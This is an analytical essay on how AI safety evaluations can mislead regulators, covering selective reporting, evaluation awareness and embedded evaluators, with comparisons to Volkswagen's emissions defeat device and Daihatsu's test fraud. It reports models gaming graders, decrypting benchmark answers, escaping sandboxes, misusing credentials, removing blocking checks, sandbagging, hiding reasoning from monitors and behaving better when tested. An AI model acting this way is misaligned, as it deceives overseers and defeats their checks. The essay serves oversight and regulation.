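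How to score cheating depends on the claim being checked. If a model steals the answer instead of writing the software, counting the attempt as a success exaggerates its engineering skill. But the attempt does show that the model can find and exploit a flaw, which matters for a claim about hacking. A report should therefore give the number of cheating attempts separately.

The rule will affect some models far more than others. The testing company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring in 0.8 per cent of cases across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures come from UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

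Developers also use AI models to grade the answers. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the graders for that card came largely from the same model family as the model they graded, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic recommends checking automated graders against human experts, and a reviewer can ask for the results.

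### Publishing the best of many results

Suppose a company measures 27 equally good variants of a model, each with a standard error of 2 points, and publishes the highest score. If the measurement errors are normally distributed, that score will on average be about two standard errors, or 4 points, too high.

On a test of a dangerous ability, the company would prefer the lowest score. If all 27 variants had a true score of 52 and the danger threshold was 50, the lowest measured score would average about 48, and the company could report that its model was below the threshold.

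*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Using data from about two million comparisons, it found that the Arena had let a few companies test many model variants privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

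*The Leaderboard Illusion* measured the effect of chance on Chatbot Arena scores by entering two identical copies of one model, because the researchers could not see the scores of Meta's variants. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. The gap was within the margin of error of about 20 points on each score, but four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models in the ranking. They disclosed this, and others could easily repeat the experiment with identical copies.

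Trying many variants is normal in development, and if the variants really differ, the winner will often be better than the rest. The bias comes from publishing the same score that the company used to pick the winner. The company can avoid this by testing the winner again on new questions and publishing the second score, whatever it is. Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to go further and publish every score permanently.

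Companies can also choose flattering comparisons. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of Google's latest flagship model, says that the model's safety report compares it with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that the new model always wins. The safety report is 217 pages long, so even a long report can have this problem. Regulators can ask for every older model's score on every measure.

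### Comparisons with people, and who set the threshold

To interpret a score on a dangerous task, a reviewer needs to know what people can do without the model. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, teams spent up to 16 hours on a task involving viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

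These figures, which thezvi quotes from the system card, suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time but does not yet give them workable plans. The time savings are estimates by people who knew they had used the model. A reviewer could measure the difference if another group attempted the same task without the model.

The reviewer also needs to know what result would have crossed the threshold. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second threshold for biological weapons, but complained that the card did not make clear what score would have. If the company decides where the threshold lies after seeing the score, it can always conclude that the score was too low.

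One of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, the previous version, involved running an online influence campaign. The company used a *helpful-only* variant, which it had not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the variant scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic judged the result inconclusive because the campaign targeted simulated people and because the test appeared saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the top to tell models apart.

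Both objections are reasonable. But the targets would have been just as unrealistic if the score had been low, and the company might then have cited that score in the card as reassurance. The reviewer should ask whether the company recorded its doubts before the test or after it saw the result.

### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, shown in its reasoning or behaviour, that someone is testing it. When asked directly, recent models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. Li and colleagues tested 12 recent models, which scored from 0.76 to 0.89 on their scale. The newest model scored highest within each of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in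 a few months.

Models also mention, without being asked, that they may be under evaluation. OpenAI researchers compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with similar situations in real use of Codex, the company's coding tool. The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of cases in the test, but in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

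Written reasoning understates test awareness because a model can recognise a test without writing about it, so Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity. An AI judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

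A regulator should not compare such figures across companies, because one company may count written remarks while another counts internal signals. Li and colleagues found that even with a single method, models could rank differently depending on which real conversations were compared with the tests.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety when the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises the test in 80 per cent of runs and always behaves well when it does, but breaks a rule in 10 per cent of the other runs. The measured rate of rule-breaking will be 2 per cent. If the model suspects a test in only 5 per cent of real sessions, the rate in real use will be 9.5 per cent.

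Real models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. In OpenAI's comparison, all six models did worse in the test than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The test measured whether models respect warnings. Models that guessed this succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts, but those that thought OpenAI was testing their resistance to malicious instructions succeeded in only 22.8 per cent. The researchers cautioned that they could only roughly match test cases with real ones.

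*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, found the more familiar pattern, in which a model behaves more safely when it suspects a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obviously dangerous request may make a model both suspicious and careful. In one episode the model reasoned that the right answer in a test might be to refuse, but then carried out the instruction.

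Experiments that change the model's belief about whether it is being tested give better evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, the publicly available version of Mythos 5.2, in a situation that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying the situation was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

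Models' awareness of being tested makes some of the improvements in Anthropic's report harder to interpret. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, down from 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Awareness probably does not explain the whole improvement, because Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3 per cent, and showed less awareness in Anthropic's audits. But cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

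OpenAI's Astra card has a similar weakness. The company took some of the hardest problems from a hacking test and planted an illicit shortcut in the surrounding software. Astra never tried to use the shortcut, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried most of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, notes that Astra's reasoning discussed how OpenAI would grade it in at least half of the runs. Its restraint in those runs is weak evidence of what it would do if it thought nobody was checking.

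### What developers do about evaluation awareness

One way to check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its results is to suppress that awareness. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with tests in that model and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions. Anthropic suggested that the model might behave worse in real use than in tests, or that it might recognise misuse partly by asking itself whether a request is a test, which it would also do with real users. If the second explanation is right, the suppression removed a useful habit and the original score was the better guide. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a related experiment in which adding or removing models' reasoning about tests changed how often they acted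 covertly.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI tried to make tests look more like real use by simulating ordinary use of a new model. The model showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as in real use. For categories of misbehaviour whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave better predictions than the previous model's record in 8 of 11 categories, and better predictions than OpenAI's difficult test prompts in 4 of 4. By the arithmetic above, four wins out of four are compatible with a true rate as low as 47 per cent, so the method needs testing on more cases. OpenAI has also acknowledged that inconsistencies in the simulated replies from software tools can reveal to a model that it is in a simulation, and that a setting one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next.

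Both companies also rely on evidence from outside the tests. Anthropic monitors its models during training and reviews transcripts of their internal use. OpenAI uses large amounts of computing power to run automated auditors that search for bad behaviour. According to Infobae, these auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, making up records and removing checks that blocked their progress.

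Much of this monitoring depends on reading a model's reasoning, which is becoming less reliable. OpenAI wrote in the Astra card that the model controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to underperform without being noticed, it succeeded. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI does not train its models against incriminating reasoning, since such training could teach them to hide it. METR also warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

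### Telling a model's behaviour from a company's cheating

Evaluation awareness can resemble a defeat device, the part or program that makes a car's emissions controls work in the test and weaken on the road. Engineers have to build a defeat device, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and decrypted the answers. Anthropic, the model's developer, reported this in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026).

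A company's responsibility depends on what it knew and did. If it found that a model's awareness of being tested strongly affected its behaviour and left this out of the report, the report could mislead even though the company did not cause the behaviour. Training the model to stop mentioning tests, so that it appears less aware of them, would be much closer to cheating. A reviewer can look for evidence of either in training records and drafts of the report.

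Undisclosed ties between a developer and a test-maker are a separate reason for suspicion. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, but the funding became public only on the day OpenAI announced o3's record score. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and admitted that it had not at first explained the agreement on data access. This does not show that OpenAI misused the problems, but readers should have known about the funding and the data agreement when they saw the score.

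### The limits that outside testers share

Developers can fairly reply that outside testers face the same limits. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Outsiders usually have less time and fewer attempts than the developer, and models can recognise outsiders' tests too. Outsiders also see less of the evidence that helps most with evaluation awareness, such as records of real use and the model's internal activity. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot check whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to the company's systems.

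The reply is right about measurement, and a regulator should not treat an outside score as the true one. But if nobody can measure an ability well, the developer has less reason to claim its model lacks it. Independent retests still help reduce selection bias, since an outside tester has no product launch at stake and did not choose among 27 variants.

In the meantime, developers can make narrower claims. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit method that produces a restricted claim instead of a score. A developer might write that this version of the model failed in all 50 attempts with the listed tools and showed signs of recognising the test in 20 of them. A reviewer can check every part of that claim, though it is less reassuring than "the model cannot do it".

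The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to supply much of the necessary detail, while SB 53 does not. For each result that supports a safety claim, a regulator should require:

- the exact version tested, its safeguards and software, and how it differs from the strongest version that customers or staff use
- the prompts, tools, extra training, and time or computing power allowed for each attempt
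- the number of attempts and successes on each task, including crashed and discarded runs, with a confidence interval
- the number of variants and repeat runs the company tested, with all their scores
- the scoring rule, including the treatment of refusals and cheating, and how often automated graders agreed with human experts
- the number, expertise and results of the people who attempted the same task, and how much time they had
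- the threshold, who set it, the date, and any later change
- how often the model showed signs of recognising the test, how the company measured this, and how the model behaved with and without them

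## Repeating the tests independently: diesel emissions and AI models

Even if a developer discloses everything on that list, a regulator still has only the developer's word that the tests gave those results. Having someone else rerun the tests would check this, but it would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because its diesel cars did pass the official emissions test. Outsiders exposed the cheating by testing the cars in a different way.

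### How diesel cars won approval

Before selling a new model in the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its application must include results from tests run under the published federal procedure and a description of every device that changes how the emissions controls work in particular conditions. Volkswagen described this process in the statement of facts it agreed with the US Department of Justice when it pleaded guilty in 2017. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own approvals, under standards at least as strict as the federal ones.

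In the EU, a carmaker applied for approval from one member state's authority, and that approval was valid in every member state. The tests usually took place in the carmaker's own laboratory or at a testing company that the carmaker paid.

Both systems relied on a laboratory test. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published second-by-second schedule of speeds and instruments analyse the exhaust. A fixed schedule makes results comparable between cars and laboratories, but it also lets engineers know in advance exactly what the car will be doing during the test.

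### The software in Volkswagen's cars

The hardest limit for diesel engines to meet was the one on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. In 2006 Volkswagen supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter US limit due in 2007 and still attracted enough buyers. Their engineers wrote software that compared the car's movements with the published test schedules. If the movements matched a schedule, the engine ran in a mode that met the limit. Otherwise the software cut back the emissions controls, and NOx rose to as much as 35 times the limit. Some engineers objected, but at a meeting in November 2006 a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

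The software sometimes treated ordinary driving as a test. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that each car started in road mode, and added a check for movement of the steering wheel, because drivers don't turn it when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the change during maintenance of cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

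Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, built a different defeat device for larger 3.0-litre engines. Cars with these engines inject a urea solution into the exhaust to break down NOx, and the software made them inject less of it on the road than in tests. The cars could then have a smaller urea tank, which left more room in the boot, and go longer between services.

### The road tests in California

The project that exposed Volkswagen began in November 2012, when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, asked for proposals to test European diesel cars sold in the United States. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) explain in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that the ICCT wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could achieve low NOx emissions. Their team at West Virginia University did the work for about $69,000.

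The team drove three cars in California in the spring of 2013. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the results without naming the makes, which the later slides identify. CARB's laboratory also tested the two Volkswagens on rollers.

| Car | NOx on five road routes, compared with the US limit | NOx in CARB's laboratory (limit about 0.044 g/km) |
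|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, about a third of the limit |
| BMW | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly route | Not tested |

The road figures came from a portable emissions measurement system, a set of gas analysers carried in the car to sample its exhaust. To rule out other explanations, the team scanned each car for fault codes before choosing it and checked the portable equipment against CARB's instruments on the Passat. They also drove with warm engines, which should have lowered the NOx readings because NOx is usually highest after a cold start. One route included Los Angeles streets that officials had used in the 1970s to design the US test schedule.

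The team also drove the Passat almost 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. On flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, emissions fell below the limit, so the car's emission controls could work outside a laboratory.

Thompson and colleagues tested three cars and wrote that their findings applied only to those three. Road driving involves hills, traffic and hard acceleration that a laboratory schedule leaves out, so road and laboratory results can differ without any cheating. The BMW's result on the hilly route may be an example. But the BMW met the limit on the other routes, which made it hard to argue that no diesel car could meet it on the road.

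European officials already knew of a similar gap. ICCT (2014) collected road data on 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and more than 6,400 kilometres, and found that they emitted about seven times the EU limit on average. All but one of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a European Commission working group that was drafting a road test. Yet no European authority exposed the Volkswagen software. Because most diesel cars had the gap, it wasn't by itself evidence against any one company.

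### From the first questions to the admission

In 2014 CARB, working with the EPA, asked Volkswagen to explain the American results. Volkswagen later admitted that it had set up a task force to prepare its answers, and that supervisors had decided to conceal the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. On 1 October 2014 employees gave CARB false reasons for the gap, including driving patterns and technical problems. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December and continued to offer software and hardware "fixes".

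CARB ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. The regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models, which put the company's future sales at risk. On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee ignored a script his supervisors had approved the day before and told CARB that some cars treated emissions differently on rollers and on the road. A supervisor admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, nearly 16 months after the West Virginia team delivered its final report. The EPA published a notice of violation on 18 September.

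The larger engines show that asking questions achieves little without tests. In January 2015 CARB refused to approve the 2016 models with 3.0-litre engines until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely confirmed this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

The Congressional Research Service reports that, after the September notice, the EPA began testing all 2015 and 2016 diesel car models sold in the United States. On 2 November, the EPA issued a second notice, covering the 3.0-litre engines. The California Air Resources Board (2015) had warned all manufacturers on 25 September that such tests would begin immediately, but its own tests still produced evidence of a defeat device, as it told Volkswagen on 2 November. Volkswagen denied this the same day, but Audi conceded it on 19 November.

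### Why the laboratory had missed it

The laboratory checks missed the cheating even though CARB was independent of Volkswagen, its instruments worked, and its staff followed the procedure. In 2013 it measured the Jetta's emissions at half the legal limit, and repeating the test on the same driving schedule would have given much the same result. Rerunning a test can catch a manufacturer that invents or misreports a result, but to catch a product that passes by detecting the test, the tester has to change something the product uses to detect it.

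US regulators had reason to expect this kind of cheating. Carder and colleagues note that the EPA sued Volkswagen over defeat devices in four 1973 models, a case the company settled for $120,000. In 1998 makers of truck engines settled similar claims for about $1 billion. The United States later required road measurements for heavy trucks but still relied on laboratory tests for cars.

### What regulators changed

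On 25 September 2015 the EPA told carmakers that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. It reserved the right to test any car under any conditions that drivers might reasonably encounter, and declined to say in advance what the tests would be. In January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose software, found through the expanded testing, that affected emissions in about 104,000 diesel vehicles.

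The EU had been preparing its road test before the scandal and made it compulsory for new car models in September 2017. The car drives for 90 to 120 minutes on ordinary city, country and motorway roads with portable instruments on board. The EU let cars emit more on the road than in the laboratory, up to the laboratory limit multiplied by a *conformity factor*. For diesel cars the laboratory limit was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre and the first factor was 2.1, so a car could emit 168 milligrams on the road. The EU lowered the factor to 1.43 for new models from 2020 and 1.1 from 2023, which allowed 114 and 88 milligrams.

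Part of this allowance covered the portable instruments' measurement error, and the rest gave carmakers time to adapt. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, arguing that the Commission had no power to weaken the limit. They won in 2018, but in 2022 the EU's highest court overturned the judgment because the cities had no standing to sue.

Approval authorities must now also check a sample of cars already in use, and accredited independent laboratories can do the same. Since September 2020 the Commission has been able to test cars itself, order recalls and fine carmakers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Under European law, others can now reopen a manufacturer's approval result at any time.

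The NOx gap has narrowed. Road and roadside measurements show that diesel cars approved under the road test emit much less NOx than earlier models, although emissions can still rise in cold weather or during hard driving, in conditions the test doesn't cover. Carbon dioxide is a useful comparison because the road test sets no limit for it. Using German drivers' fuel records, ICCT researchers estimated that actual carbon dioxide emissions exceeded official figures by about 8 per cent for cars registered in 2018 and about 14 per cent for those registered in 2022. The cars came from the same companies and laboratories, so carmakers seem to have closed the gap mainly for the pollutant that the road test limits.

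### Cheating without software at Daihatsu

Daihatsu, a Japanese carmaker owned by Toyota, cheated on tests without building anything into the cars it sold. In April 2023, after a whistleblower came forward, it admitted altering the door linings of cars used in side-collision tests. That December, an independent committee reported 174 irregularities in 25 categories of test, the oldest from 1989. They affected 64 models, including some sold under other companies' brands. In some crash tests, engineers had set off the airbags with a timer because the control unit that should have triggered them was not ready. The committee blamed extremely tight development schedules.

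Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models. Japan's transport ministry withdrew approval for three of them, but its checks found that most of the cars met the safety standards. So the cheating could have gone on for years without an unusual number of accidents to reveal it.

An official could have caught this by repeating the same crash test on a car from a dealer. That would not have worked against Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official test. A regulator who suspects that a company prepared a special test sample should rerun the same test on the product customers buy, and one who suspects that the product detects tests should run a different test. AI models need both checks, since a developer may test a version that it never releases, and models often recognise tests.

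### What an outside tester of AI models may see

Anyone could borrow a Volkswagen and put instruments in it, but most outside testers of AI models depend on the developer for access. They may get only the access any customer has, or much more.

| Access | What the tester can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product behaves with its safeguards on | Abilities that the safeguards block, and models for internal use |
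| Version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its filters | Why it succeeded or failed |
| Reasoning traces (the model's written working) | Whether it noticed the test, cheated or held back | Anything it does not write down |
| Weights, or tools for studying the model's internal activity | Whether extra training brings out an ability, and whether internal signals show test recognition | How the company uses the model |
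| Training records and earlier versions | When a behaviour first appeared, and whether training rewarded it | What staff knew and decided |
| Staff and internal records | Whether the company followed its procedures and left out any results | Anything staff fear to mention or did not record |

Models with public weights are the exception, because regulators can download and run them without the developer's cooperation. The West Virginia team tested Volkswagen's cars in much the same way, without the company's help. In September 2025 the US government's CAISI published tests of three models by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it had downloaded and run itself. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting past safeguards, against 8 per cent for the American models in the comparison.

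For other models, testers have usually received a nearly finished version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught incidents like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development. Some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the controls around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every place it runs. Apollo sells monitoring software and hopes to be hired for embedded evaluation, so it stands to gain from this conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

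Brundage and colleagues grade outside checks by how much auditors must take on trust. They define four "AI Assurance Levels" and recommend the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation.

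### What outside tests have found

METR has tested OpenAI's models under different conditions. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that METR had only "limited access" to information about o3 when it examined the model in 2025, which made the results hard to interpret. A few months later, METR had access to GPT-5 for about four weeks before release, along with the model's reasoning traces and OpenAI's answers to questions about its training. It estimated the model's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. METR agreed with OpenAI that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk of the kinds METR examined, but OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's text before publication.

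Government testers have mostly added findings about safeguards. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which an attacker could have combined to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute had access to versions of the system with some safeguards removed, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. These findings contradicted what OpenAI had believed about its own defences. The institute later got past the hacking filter of GPT-5.3-Codex.

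In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it deceived people unusually often, and advised Anthropic not to release that version to the public or to its own staff. Anthropic published the advice, traced much of the behaviour to a mistake in training, and said it had largely corrected the problem before release. Because customers never received the version Apollo tested, a reviewer would need outside results on the final model to confirm the correction.

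Outside evaluators got their deepest access in the summer of 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to work inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers used laptops that never left the building and had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had removed from it.

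Testers with access only to the public product could hardly have found weaknesses in a monitoring system that customers never use directly. But none of these tests was a random check of the developer's published figures. The outside testers mostly looked for new problems. That work is valuable, but a regulator still does not know how often rerunning the tests would reproduce the numbers in a system card.

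### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to placing outside evaluators, called *embedded evaluators*, inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access", and critics later judged the companies' plans by that standard.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture will also work as evaluators. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not clearly meet this standard. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*,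 it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and Anthropic pays for its evaluation work.

METR's team at Anthropic has six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubted that six people could audit a frontier developer. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, and that a small team with an employee's access also has as much to read as an employee. His firm sells security services, but his point about the team's size is hard to dispute.

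OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a further test of its monitoring | Two assessments |
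| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Not stated |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to checking a self-report. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) lists the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can query unfinished versions of models and see training results, including the reasoning and rewards. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests, which matters because a weak test produces the same reassuring result whoever runs it. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment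 Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will share findings with the public as well as the company.

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors may ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

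The restrictions on conversations could matter more than those on documents. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. At Volkswagen, an employee's unauthorised remark ended the deception. Staff may also be nervous about speaking to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever account is right, evaluators should ask how the company protects employees who speak to them.

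Apollo got better publication terms than METR and Redwood had in the summer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions, and may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. A regulator reading Apollo's reports should start with the passages on what Apollo could not assess, since these will show where the regulator still has to trust the developer's claims.

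### How many results to rerun

Even an embedded team cannot repeat every test. If the developer knows which results outsiders will check, it can take care over those and neglect the rest. The regulator should therefore wait until the developer has submitted its report, then randomly choose which tests to repeat.

Suppose a report contains 100 results and 5 of them are wrong. An evaluator reruns 10 tests chosen at random. The probability that all 10 come from the 95 correct results is (95/100) × (94/99) × … × (86/91), or about 58 per cent, so the evaluator has a 42 per cent chance of catching at least one error. With 25 reruns the chance rises to 77 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the evaluator would have to rerun 45.

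An evaluator can do much better by sampling where errors would matter most. If only 20 of the 100 results support the developer's conclusion that the model is safe to release, and all 5 errors are among them, rerunning 10 of those 20 at random has a 98 per cent chance of catching at least one error. A developer trying to make a dangerous model look safe would have little reason to falsify the other 80. The evaluator should still rerun a few of those, because careless mistakes can occur anywhere.

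These figures hold only if a rerun always exposes a wrong result, and AI scores are often too noisy for that. If a developer reports that its model succeeded in 8 of 50 attempts at a task and an evaluator gets 12 of 50, the gap of 8 percentage points is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. With the same success rates over 500 attempts each, the gap would be more than three standard errors. If each rerun had only an even chance of exposing a wrong result, 25 reruns would catch at least one error 49 per cent of the time instead of 77 per cent.

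The evaluator and the developer should agree in advance on how large a difference between their results counts as a failure. Otherwise the developer can dismiss any gap as noise, and the evaluator can call any gap a failure. For each result in the sample, the developer should give the evaluator the exact model version, the software around it and the prompts, so that the rerun differs only in who carries it out. An unexplained failure should lead to more reruns, since one wrong result in a sample of 10 suggests others in the remaining 90.

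Random reruns would have found many of Daihatsu's irregularities but none of Volkswagen's, because Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested. To check whether an AI model also recognises tests, the evaluator needs a second set that the developer has not seen. One way to make it is to rewrite part of the sample so that the same tasks look like ordinary work, with realistic files, unfinished conversations and no hint of a score. The evaluator can then compare the model's behaviour in both versions.

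### How far the comparison with cars holds

Developers, like carmakers, often know the test in advance. Many benchmarks are public, and a developer that runs its own tests knows what is in them. Models, like diesel cars, can also behave differently in use than in testing. The lessons about changing the test and keeping some of it secret therefore apply well to AI. The AI Office could do both when it evaluates models directly under Article 92 of the AI Act, and a testing institute could keep a private set of tasks and replace any that leak.

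Diesel emissions are easier to compare across tests than the risks of AI models. Grams of NOx per kilometre mean the same thing in a laboratory and on a mountain road, and the law set a limit that the cars had to meet. The Jetta exceeded it by at least 15 times, which was too much to blame on the instruments. There is no agreed unit for how much a model would help someone build a weapon or how likely it is to deceive its developer, so a modest gap between a developer's score and an outsider's is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

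AI products also change faster than cars. The West Virginia team tested cars in 2013, and regulators could still examine the same models in 2015 because hundreds of thousands of them were on the road. A developer can replace an AI model, its filters or its instructions overnight, and outsiders may then be unable to repeat the original test. Regulators could require developers to keep a working copy of every version described in a report, along with the software used to test it, for as long as the report remains in force.

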